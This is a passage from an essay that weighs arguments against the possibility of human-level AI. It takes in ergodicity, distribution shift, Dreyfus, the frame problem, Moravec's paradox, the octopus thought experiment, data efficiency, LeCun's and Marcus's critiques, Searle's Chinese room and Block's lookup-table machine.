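Landgrebe and Smith put most weight on ergodicity. A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity $X$, if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once:

$$\frac{X_1+X_2+\dots+X_n}{n}\;\to\;\mathbb{E}[X]\quad\text{as }n\text{ grows}$$

The left side is the average of $X$ over $n$ successive moments in a single history. The right side, the expectation, is the average over all possible histories, each weighted by its probability. For example, the average will be close to 3.5 whether you roll one die 10,000 times or 10,000 dice once. Ole Peters explains in *The ergodicity problem in economics* that scientists like to assume ergodicity because they can often replace a description of how something changes with a much simpler one in terms of probabilities.

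Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Peters to show what happens when the assumption fails. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is

$$\tfrac12\times1.5+\tfrac12\times0.6=1.05$$

so the bet seems to grow by 5 per cent a round. But a player who gets one head and one tail is left with $1.5\times0.6=0.9$ of the original stake. Over many rounds heads and tails come up about equally often, so the typical factor per round is $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.949$, a loss of about 5 per cent.

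Two rounds show how both figures can be right. The four equally likely results multiply a player's wealth by 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36. Their average is 1.1025, which is $1.05^2$, but three players in four have lost money. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the average final wealth is about $13,000 and the median is 52 cents. Roughly one player in 25,000 gets at least 70 heads and finishes with more than $46 million, and these few players account for most of the average.

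Anyone who knew only the average would be badly wrong about nearly every player, but the gamble is still very easy to model. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) shows that in this kind of game the change in the *logarithm* of wealth is ergodic. Heads adds 0.405 to the logarithm and tails subtracts 0.511, so it falls by about 0.053 a round on average, whether one follows a single player for a long time or averages over all of them, which corresponds to the factor of 0.949.

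A process can therefore be non-ergodic in one quantity and have a simple, exact model in terms of another. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the gamble doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. But their objection then rests on the lack of patterns, which non-ergodicity doesn't establish. Human life has plenty of recurrent patterns, including grammar, arithmetic and the way cups fall off tables. The question is whether there are enough of them to support human-level ability, which the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't settle.

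### When the future differs from the training data

To apply this to AI, Landgrebe and Smith start from what statisticians call the empirical risk. It is the program's average error on its training examples, and training reduces it:

$$\frac{\ell(f(x_1),y_1)+\ell(f(x_2),y_2)+\dots+\ell(f(x_n),y_n)}{n}$$

- $f$ is the program that the training adjusts.
- $x_i$ is one of the $n$ training examples, and $y_i$ is the right answer to it.
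- $\ell$ is the loss, a number that measures how far the program's answer is from the right one.

Developers care about the average loss on cases the program will handle later. With enough examples, the empirical risk is a good estimate of it, provided that the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each sort of case turns up as often as before. Suppose a program learns from last year's journeys how long a bus takes to cross a city, and then the council closes a bridge. More data from last year won't help it predict journey times after the closure. Researchers call such a change in distribution "distribution shift".

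Landgrebe and Smith hold that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future will always differ from the training data and nobody can adequately sample human behaviour. If they are right, low error in training does not guarantee good performance later.

That conclusion is correct as far as it goes, but non-ergodicity differs from distribution shift. In Peters's gamble, wealth is non-ergodic but the coin never changes. How well a program's learning carries over to later rounds depends on what it has learned. A program that learned typical levels of wealth from early rounds would soon be badly wrong, while one that learned the odds and the two factors would stay right.

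A machine that learns from past data may still succeed without a guarantee that what it learned will keep working. People also learn from a past that differs from the future, and they have no such guarantee. If lacking one ruled out intelligence, it would rule out human intelligence too.

Supporters of neural networks sometimes reply with the universal approximation theorem, which implies that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith rightly answer that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network. They also object that it assumes a fixed function, whereas people's behaviour changes with the situation. This second objection is less convincing, because a fixed rule can take the situation as an input. For example, the rule "drive on the side that everyone else is driving on" works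 in both France and Britain.

Landgrebe and Smith had applied similar reasoning to conversation in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), arguing that it was mathematically impossible to program a machine to master human dialogue in its full generality. They said that machine learning had worked for translation but that nobody could extend it to dialogue. The book adds, as Rapaport quotes it, that people could not "even begin to collect" enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation.

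There are far more possible conversations than anyone could record, but a learner doesn't need an example of each. A child who has learned long multiplication can multiply any two 20-digit numbers, even though nobody has seen more than a tiny fraction of such pairs. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject. A sceptic can still say that they haven't mastered dialogue in its full generality, but the claim that machine learning couldn't be extended to dialogue now looks much less plausible.

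### Not yet, or never?

Landgrebe and Smith say they mean "impossible" in the mathematical sense, and give the halting problem as an example. Rapaport replies that they have no proof of that kind. They repeatedly write in their book that no *known* type of mathematical model fits complex systems, or that no *existing* form of mathematics can describe the nervous system. He finds the same gap in many arguments against AI, since the lack of a known method doesn't mean there is none to discover.

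They try to close the gap by arguing that the necessary advance would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, considered such a revolution impossible. Rapaport answers that the opinion of two great physicists is not proof.

He also points out that Stefan Thurner, Rudolf Hanel and Peter Klimek, whose textbook on complex systems is cited in the book, reject the view that nobody will ever understand such systems and describe them as "algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith respond that these algorithms are the ones running in nature, and that people can't work out what they are. That may be so, but they are assuming the claim they need to prove.

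Their 2026 essay clarifies what kind of impossibility they can support. They say that a computer might be able to simulate the brain in principle but that the models are unobtainable in practice. They also say that no machine will *ever* achieve human-level intelligence. To get from the first claim to the second, they would need to show that every possible route is impractical, including routes that don't involve modelling a brain. Instead, they offer their belief that the human mind can't create the mathematics, even with the help of optimisation algorithms. This is a forecast about what mathematicians can do, which AI has been changing in 2026.

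### Does AI have to copy the brain?

Landgrebe and Smith say that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. Rapaport thinks this is the wrong goal, because an AI system has to produce results as good as a person's but doesn't have to produce them the way a brain does. Two programs, for example, can alphabetize the same list of names through completely different steps. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, and forgets about rockets. People also differ a lot in ability, so a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

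Landgrebe and Smith answer that they never asked for a *perfect* emulation, and their definition of an adequate model does permit harmless errors. But the definition also makes adequacy depend on the model's purpose. If the purpose is to do the tasks that people do, the obvious way to test whether a program is adequate is to give it those tasks.

In places they do seem to ask for more than people can manage. Rapaport quotes a passage in which they demand that self-driving cars have the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. We have no such proof for human drivers. A car that has fewer serious accidents than human drivers do would drive at least as well as a person, even if some of its accidents were of a new kind.

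Rapaport also asks what turbulence, one of the book's examples of a process that resists modelling, has to do with thinking. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the blood supplying the brain is full of turbulence. But a laptop's fan also produces turbulent air, and we can know what the laptop will compute without modelling that air. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that intelligence needs the whole system to be working, because drugs and disease can impair thought. These effects show that a brain depends on its chemistry. A laptop depends on its chemistry too, but a computer made of different materials can run the same programs.

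The best evidence that the brain is too complex for a computer to match comes from the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. *Your Book Review* (2023), a contest entry on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that scientists had mapped all the connections between these neurons but still couldn't model the worm's behaviour. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon emulate a human brain, which has 86 billion neurons. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because their developers didn't start from a map of a brain.

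Simon makes a similar point with music. The SP-1200, a drum machine and sampler popular in the 1980s, couldn't reproduce the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing, but hip-hop producers made records with it. A critic who said the results weren't music would have to explain why those variations were essential. Similarly, someone who says that a machine can't be intelligent without the brain's complexity has to explain why intelligence requires that complexity.

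### Coping without a model

As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith think that a physical system, the brain, can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. So some physical systems can cope with an unpredictable world without a mathematical model of it, and Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why a machine would need one.

Their best answer is that brains and machines have different origins. Evolution produced brains without a plan, but engineers have to meet a specification. Landgrebe and Smith say this requires a mathematical model that predicts how the finished product will behave, so engineers can build only logic systems, and a computer is still a logic system whatever program it runs. On this view, an organism can deal with real novelty because it is itself a complex system. Intelligence could then be entirely physical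 and still be impossible to engineer.

This position is consistent, but its account of engineering is doubtful. Farmers bred sheepdogs without a model of the dog's brain. The developers of a language model choose a network and a training procedure, then run tests to find out what they have made. Landgrebe and Smith have acknowledged that engineers rely on tests where they have no mathematical model, as with the friction of tyres. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer remarks that "we build stuff we don't understand all the time", and suggests another lesson from the book, that the complexity of intelligent systems might prevent anyone from formally proving that they are safe, even if it doesn't prevent anyone from building them.

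It is also unclear why running on a logic system should limit what a program can do. The book argues that a program is only a process inside a computer, and a computer is a logic system, so the program can only be a model of a logic system. Simon objects that this confuses what a model is made of with what it is a model *of*. His counterexample is the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. These rules are simple, but in general the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such programs only mimic some of the output of complex systems, but output is what matters when the question is what machines can do.

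Simple devices can also cope with changes they don't predict. Simon mentions the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. Two weights spin with the engine and swing outwards as it speeds up, which closes the steam valve a little. When the engine slows, they drop back and open the valve. This keeps the speed fairly steady when the load changes, without predicting the change. Engineers can predict the governor's behaviour very well, so it is a logic system by Landgrebe and Smith's standards.

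Simon thinks that people often get by in similarly simple ways. Someone unsure of the weather, for example, packs both sun cream and an umbrella. If "coping" means doing as well as someone who had adequate models of the weather, the stock market and other people, then humans don't cope. If it means getting by as humans do, there is no obvious reason why a computer couldn't cope too. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the argument Simon criticises is flawed, but say it is his reconstruction, not their argument. They think the mistake is to treat the brain as a computer at all.

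Even if the brain isn't a computer, a computer might still match its abilities, as a plane can fly without being a bird. The phrase "without any preparation" is also a big exaggeration. Adults can deal with many new situations that newborns can't, but they have decades of experience and brains that evolution has been shaping for hundreds of millions of years.

Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction. They expect machines to fail on tests whose questions are kept out of the training data, continually renewed and hard to optimise for, because they think a machine can't handle strings of words it wasn't trained on. The evidence so far counts against this prediction. They concede that models still have some success on tests designed to resist contamination, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that had no existing proofs to train on.

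## Does intelligence need a body, common sense or a new kind of AI?

Landgrebe and Smith think nobody can engineer anything that works like a mind. Other sceptics say machines lack something specific, such as a body, common sense, experience of the things that words refer to, or a better internal design. Engineers may be able to supply what is missing, so such an argument can be correct about one way of building AI without ruling out others.

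### Dreyfus against rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in a 1965 paper, *Alchemy and AI*, and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. At the time, most of the field worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules as symbols and a program draws conclusions from them. Dreyfus argued that this work relied on four assumptions and could not succeed unless at least one was true. He said researchers treated these assumptions as axioms when they were only hypotheses.

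| Assumption | What it says | Does a neural network need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | The brain processes information with something like on/off switches | No. A network doesn't have to work the way a brain does |
| Psychological | The mind applies formal rules to bits of information | No. A network could learn to do what people do even if people think in some other way |
| Epistemological | Formal rules can express all knowledge | Only in a weak sense. Some program has to reproduce the skill, but nobody has to write the knowledge down |
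| Ontological | The world consists of independent facts that independent symbols can represent | No. What a network learns is spread over millions of numbers, and no single number has to stand for a fact |

Dreyfus thought that most skill is know-how, which people use without consulting rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described a learner driver who changes gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number. An experienced driver just changes gear at the right moment and often couldn't say what the rule was. The brothers also had a chess master, Julio Kaplan, play at five seconds a move while adding numbers read out to him at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

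The experiment is decent evidence that expert play doesn't depend on conscious calculation, but it doesn't show that computers can't play that way. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network to choose a chess move from the current position alone, without looking ahead, and it reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people. It had learned from the evaluations of a conventional chess program, which does look ahead. The computer that runs such a network follows rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules about chess.

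Dreyfus was largely right about symbolic AI, but the four assumptions he criticised don't give him an argument against machines that learn. He made a separate argument about those in the 1992 edition of his book, where he pointed out that any set of examples supports many generalisations. He thought a network would settle on the ones people find natural only if it had a similar body and shared their needs, desires and emotions. Language models are evidence against this, because they have no bodies or biological needs, yet they usually generalise from a few examples in roughly the way the user intended. A likely reason is that they learned from text written by people with bodies and needs, which already reflects what people care about. But a good deal of know-how never gets written down, and Dreyfus's criticism still has force there.

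### The frame problem

Dreyfus's complaint that rules can't capture context has a more exact counterpart in the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Suppose a robot's program stores facts about a room as sentences of logic, such as "the cup is on the table", "the lamp is on" and "the wall is white". It also has a rule for each action, such as "after the robot moves the cup to the shelf, the cup is on the shelf". This rule covers only the cup, so after the move the program can't infer that the lamp is still on. The programmer has to add a statement that moving the cup doesn't affect the lamp, and another for the wall. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, the program would need nearly 100,000 statements about things that don't change.

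The obvious fix is a default rule that nothing changes unless another rule specifies that it does. Logicians took about twenty years to get this right, because a default must allow for exceptions, and in ordinary logic new information never cancels an earlier conclusion. By the early 1990s they had versions that worked for well-defined cases, but the programmer still had to list everything that each action changes. For example, moving the cup also moves the tea in it, uncovers the letter underneath and may wake a cat sleeping nearby.

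Dennett told a story in 1984 about a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions before it acts. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. They program a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, but its bomb goes off while the robot is still identifying the thousands it should ignore.

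The story shows why the problem was so serious for rule-based AI. A program has to take a step to decide that a fact is irrelevant, and there is no end to the facts it might have to consider. Dreyfus thought people avoid the problem because their goals, bodies and culture already make a few features of a situation stand out as important.

Language models don't go through a list of facts either. Training adjusts them so that some parts of a prompt affect the output more than others. They have become good at a test of common sense that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. In one example, a program has to identify what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase, though the grammar stays the same. The best program in a 2016 contest got 58 per cent of such questions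 right, when guessing would get about half. By 2019 a language model got 90 per cent. Some of the original sentences were on the web, but later models also did well on a much larger set of new ones.

Engineers have therefore worked around the frame problem without really solving it. Nobody has a theory that predicts when a network will pick out the relevant facts, so the only way to find out is to test it, preferably in situations that were not in its training data.

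### Why towels are harder than chess

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers could do well on intelligence tests and at draughts, yet it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined animals' ability to see and move over hundreds of millions of years, so these abilities take no conscious effort. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people find it hard because they aren't very good at it. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to program.

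Chess also suits computers. The program receives the exact position, every move has a known effect, and practice games against itself require almost no resources. Laundry has none of these advantages. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) points out that a shirt may be inside out with one sleeve hidden, and that picking up one corner moves the rest. Human hands are also hard to replicate. Newman's *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026) says they each have about two dozen ways of bending and 17,000 touch sensors. Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot's fingertip, but the sensors can't withstand heavy use. Newman also notes that language models had books and the web to learn from.

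General-purpose robots improved quickly in 2026 but are still well short of people. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, nearly a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. But a running track is predictable, and according to an article in The Conversation, no robot can yet reliably do a whole load of laundry. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, had already identified the biggest challenge as generalisation rather than agility. Generalisation means doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects.

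In September 2026, the robot maker Figure tested its humanoids in 30 homes they had never been in. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and completed 56 per cent of the trials. A Chinese report, 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, explains that tidying meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, that finishing part of a task earned no marks, and that a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. Figure chose the three tasks and had trained the robots on them elsewhere, so the test shows that they could cope with unfamiliar homes and objects, but not whether they could cope with unfamiliar chores.

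Robots are more reliable when the job is narrow. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a machine from the French company Gobano Robotics that folded white towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours. The company reported a success rate of 99.5 per cent, and the machine worked at 68 per cent of a person's speed. In a ten-month pilot at a BMW factory in 2025, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds. Robots in homes still need more human help. Salvador notes that owners of NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, can book a remote expert to supervise it through harder tasks. In a discussion that AIhub (2026) published in November, the roboticist Joydeep Biswas described an inflection in what humanoids can do over the past couple of years, but said it "is absolutely not the case" that a working humanoid can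 take a person's place today.

Moravec's paradox explains why robots are behind, but it doesn't suggest that they will stay behind. It also has limited bearing on human-level AI as defined at the start, which concerns cognitive tasks. People with severe paralysis can reason, plan and hold conversations, so a machine shouldn't need to fold towels to qualify as human-level AI. But perceiving an unfamiliar room and planning what to do in it are cognitive tasks, and a failure rate of 44 per cent suggests that machines still fall short in these as well as in dexterity.

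Some sceptics make the stronger claim that a machine can't learn what words mean without some contact with the world.

### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They define form as the marks or sounds, and meaning as the link between an expression and what the speaker uses it to communicate, which is usually something outside language.

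Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes excellent at predicting how each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. Its small talk is convincing. Then the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some nearby sticks as a defence. They say the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. They expect it to fail in the same way if asked to help build a catapult for coconuts.

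The story contains two claims, one about ability and the other about meaning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) separates them by imagining an octopus that the islanders never detect. In that version, its messages still have no meaning of their own, only what the islanders read into them. This claim about meaning is close to Searle's Chinese room argument, and no performance test could settle it.

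Bender and Koller's original version does predict performance, and its predictions have held up badly. Language models now give sensible, specific advice about the bear and the catapult. Bender and Koller also predicted that a model trained purely on text couldn't learn arithmetic, but Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, points out that even small networks have since learned to add whole numbers. GPT-4's success in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) is weaker evidence, because a short chat is mostly the sort of small talk the octopus could manage.

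These models had advantages the octopus lacked. The web contains a great deal of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had heard only two people chatting. Many recent models also learn from images, and companies train them further on people's ratings of their answers. These differences are a fair defence of the story but not of the general claim, because text from the web is still form, and GPT-3 could already do some arithmetic in 2020 after training on text alone.

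Guerzhoy argues that the octopus is in much the same position as a scientist. Astronomers could not touch the planets, and Kepler worked largely from Tycho Brahe's observations. Many theories fitted the data, including ones in which everything went round the Earth. Scientists made progress by preferring simple theories that predicted well, and the octopus could likewise look for the simplest account of a world that would produce the messages it hears. This preference for simplicity is an inductive bias, like the ones that help networks learn from photographs. Guerzhoy thinks Bender and Koller overlooked how much a learner with a suitable bias could recover from text. He adds in his paper on complexity theory that whether induction works depends on what the universe is like, so nobody can rule it out without evidence about ours.

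There is some direct evidence that text contains information about the physical world. Language models represent each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and vision models do the same for pictures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map one set of embeddings precisely onto the other and find the right visual concept from its text embedding alone. So some of the relations between things that a vision model learns from pictures are also present in text. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that whether this gives the model's words meaning depends on the theory of meaning, and that a model may have something like the *sense* of a word, the way it presents a thing, without having its *reference*, the thing itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided over whether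 language models understand the text they produce.

Even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning, their argument applies only to systems trained on form alone, which excludes a robot with cameras. In 2024 researchers at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one baby wore on his head between the ages of six months and two years. Given a word and four pictures, the network picked the right picture 62 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. The result is modest, but the network learned words together with images of the things they refer to.

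### How much a child hears

The recordings captured only a small part of what that baby heard, but children still learn language from far fewer words than language models do. By a common estimate, a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most about 90 million by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or around 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

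Current training methods get much less out of each word than children do. But for learning language itself, the gap is smaller than the difference in word counts. Since 2023 researchers have run a contest called BabyLM for models trained on at most 100 million words. In its first year, the winners scored higher on the contest's language tests than models trained on trillions of words. Much of the extra text probably teaches models facts, programming and dozens of languages, a range of knowledge that no child has.

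Children also have data that isn't words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes this comparison:

- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second. That comes to about $10^{14}$ bytes.
- The text used to train a large language model also comes to about $10^{14}$ bytes, and would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

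LeCun infers that text alone will never be enough for human-level AI. But children who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason, so the number of bytes that reach the eye can't be what matters most. These children can still touch, hear, move around and try things, and LeCun might fairly say that acting on the world is the important part.

Evolution gives children a head start as well. It can't have stored much knowledge directly, because the human genome holds less than a billion bytes, but it may have produced a much better way of learning, and engineers could look for one too. It might be fairer to compare an adult with a model that has finished its main training. In 2024 Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The model then translated from English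 into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

A shortage of data therefore doesn't prevent every machine, or even every language model, from reaching human-level intelligence. It is a serious obstacle in fields with little data, and robotics is the clearest case. Figure collected more data and trained its robots on a large record of human behaviour. Salvador reports that the robots completed 56 per cent of the household trials with this training and 9 per cent without it.

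### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build an alternative to language models. He accepts that they are useful but thinks that making them bigger won't lead to human-level AI. One of his arguments is mathematical. A language model produces its answer one token at a time. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back, then the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is right is

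$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

The formula is correct, but it applies only if a model can't recover from a mistake, and models can. GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded in all eight of its trials on the Erdős unit distance conjecture, using an average of about 107,000 reasoning tokens per trial. At one fatal error per thousand tokens, the chance of success in a single trial would have been around $10^{-46}$. Even at one per 100,000, the chance of eight successes in a row would have been about 1 in 5,000. Models make mistakes much more often than that, so they must be catching most of them.

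LeCun's other argument is better. People can choose an action by imagining its consequences, which requires a model of how the world works. He thinks a machine should learn such a model from video, without trying to predict every detail. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a system that tries to will waste most of its computation. His design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next. In 2025 his group at Meta trained a system of this kind on over a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data.

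This is evidence that LeCun's method works for some tasks, but it doesn't show that language models can't do them. Figure's results partly fit his view. Its previous robots used a network that was first trained on images and text, and 腾讯科技 reports that the new one learned from human behaviour alone. But the new one is still a large neural network that gets a lot of general training and then practises particular tasks. Language models are trained the same way. If this approach works for robots, then mainly the data needed to change.

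The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training examples and badly on cases that differ too much, and that they need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. In 2025 he drew on an Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n-1$ moves, so 8 discs need 255 moves and 10 need 1,023. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy collapsed as the number of discs grew, even when the researchers gave them the procedure for solving the puzzle.

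An ordinary program solves the puzzle perfectly in a few lines, which supports Marcus's view that explicit rules are better for some jobs. But most people would also make a mistake somewhere if they wrote out a thousand moves by hand, and many of the models Apple tested could have written the program. Marcus replies that a model that succeeds by writing and running code is neurosymbolic, and that its success proves him right.

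He may well be right, but the claim is much less sceptical than it sounds. Companies now routinely let models run code and use proof checkers, so a limit on networks without such tools doesn't limit the systems people use. Dreyfus argued that AI relied too much on symbols, while Marcus thinks it relies on them too little, and both could be correct about the AI of their time.

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was only about scaling up current approaches, so the result doesn't show that experts doubt human-level AI is possible, though people often cite it as evidence of that. Someone who expects AGI within five years with a new method could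 have given the same answer. The respondents also weren't a random sample of researchers.

Opinion has remained split since then. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and once one of the strongest believers in scale, said that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, and that current methods would make some further progress and then stall. Legg, however, gives a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028. The systems that produced the mathematical results of 2026 were still language models, which have advanced much further than many sceptics expected. But mathematics has plenty of written examples and an automatic way of checking answers, and household robotics has neither. The doubters in the survey could still be right about AGI, particularly if AGI has to include learning a new job from a few weeks' experience, as people do.

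## Is a machine that performs like a person intelligent?

People who argue from logic, complexity or embodiment try to identify something that a machine can't do. In his Chinese room argument, Searle instead starts by supposing that the machine gets everything right.

### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to programs of the 1970s that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a program could answer "no", although the story doesn't include this fact. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

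Searle knew no Chinese. He imagined sitting in a locked room with a rulebook in English while people outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing. The rules tell him which characters to write in reply, and they identify each character only by its shape. Unknown to him, the sheets contain stories and questions, and he is passing back answers as good as a native speaker's. He argues roughly as follows:

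1. A program specifies what to do with symbols purely by their shape.
2. Searle could carry out any such program by hand without understanding a word of Chinese.
3. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant that Searle lacks.
4. So running a program is never enough, by itself, to make something understand Chinese.

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers might understand things too, but he claimed that a program alone doesn't provide those powers.

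Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, just as a person understands English though no single neuron does. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and work entirely in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand the questions. But his critics can say that his brain would now support two sets of processes, one for English and one for Chinese, and that questioning him in English can't show whether the Chinese set produces understanding.

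Our intuitions about this case are also hard to trust because it is so unlike anything we know. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) does about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one a second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token, not the afternoon of shuffling slips of paper that a reader might picture. This makes it less convincing to say that the system obviously wouldn't understand Chinese, though it doesn't show that it would.

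Another reply is that the room lacks contact with the world, so the computer should control a robot with cameras and arms. Searle points out that people who give this reply concede that handling symbols isn't enough. He adds that he could sit inside the robot's head, receiving symbols that happen to come from a camera and sending out symbols that happen to move the arms, without knowing what any of them meant.

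A third group proposes a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thinks neither the man nor the pipes would understand anything, because they copy only the pattern of the brain's activity and not its power to produce understanding.

This answer is the hardest for him to defend, because if the pipes influence one another exactly as the neurons do, he needs to say what else a brain has that matters. He compares understanding to digestion and photosynthesis, which depend on particular chemistry, but he never identifies the chemistry that understanding would depend on.

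In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about two-thirds said the room doesn't understand Chinese, and fewer than a fifth said it does. Cognitive scientists seem to have been less convinced. Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published the argument, wrote in 2001 that the overwhelming majority still thought the argument was wrong.

Whoever is right, the room's answers are perfect in every version of the argument, so the argument sets no limit on what a machine can do. It also doesn't show that a machine could give such answers, because Searle only supposes that the program exists.

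### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a different machine to show that intelligence can't just be a matter of behaviour. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation up to a certain length. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. Its answers always fit the context, but it only looks them up. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers.

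Unlike Searle, Block did not object to programs as such. He thought a program that worked out its answers in the right way could be intelligent, but that this one is not intelligent, because of how it gets its answers.

The table would be enormous. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, the number of possible texts of 1,000 characters is

$$50^{1000}\approx10^{1699}$$

The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms, and 1,000 characters is only a minute or so of conversation. Nearly all possible texts of that length are gibberish, which the table can leave out. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that each letter of ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information, which would leave about $2^{1000}$, or $10^{301}$, sensible texts. The machine also needs only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so if the judge types half the characters, the table must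 still store about $2^{500}$, or $10^{150}$, conversations.

Block's defenders think the machine's size doesn't matter, because he was asking what intelligence *is*. If an unintelligent thing could behave perfectly, then intelligence and perfect behaviour are different things, even if the universe is too small to contain it. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin adds that once we know an unintelligent system can produce the behaviour, how small such a system could be is an open question. He thinks language models show that it can be much smaller than the universe.

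That last step assumes that language models aren't intelligent, which is the point in dispute. The size of the table does matter when we ask what behaviour is *evidence* for. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that no machine small enough to exist could store its replies for a long enough test, so a machine that passed one would have to produce them some other way. A language model with a trillion parameters is a tiny fraction of the size of Block's table, so although it can store some answers word for word, it must work out the great majority from something much more compact.

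Block is right that behaviour can't define intelligence, but as Shieber argues, it can be very good evidence of a general ability. Behaviour is weaker evidence that the ability works the way ours does, because there may be many compact ways to hold a conversation.

### The case from behaviour

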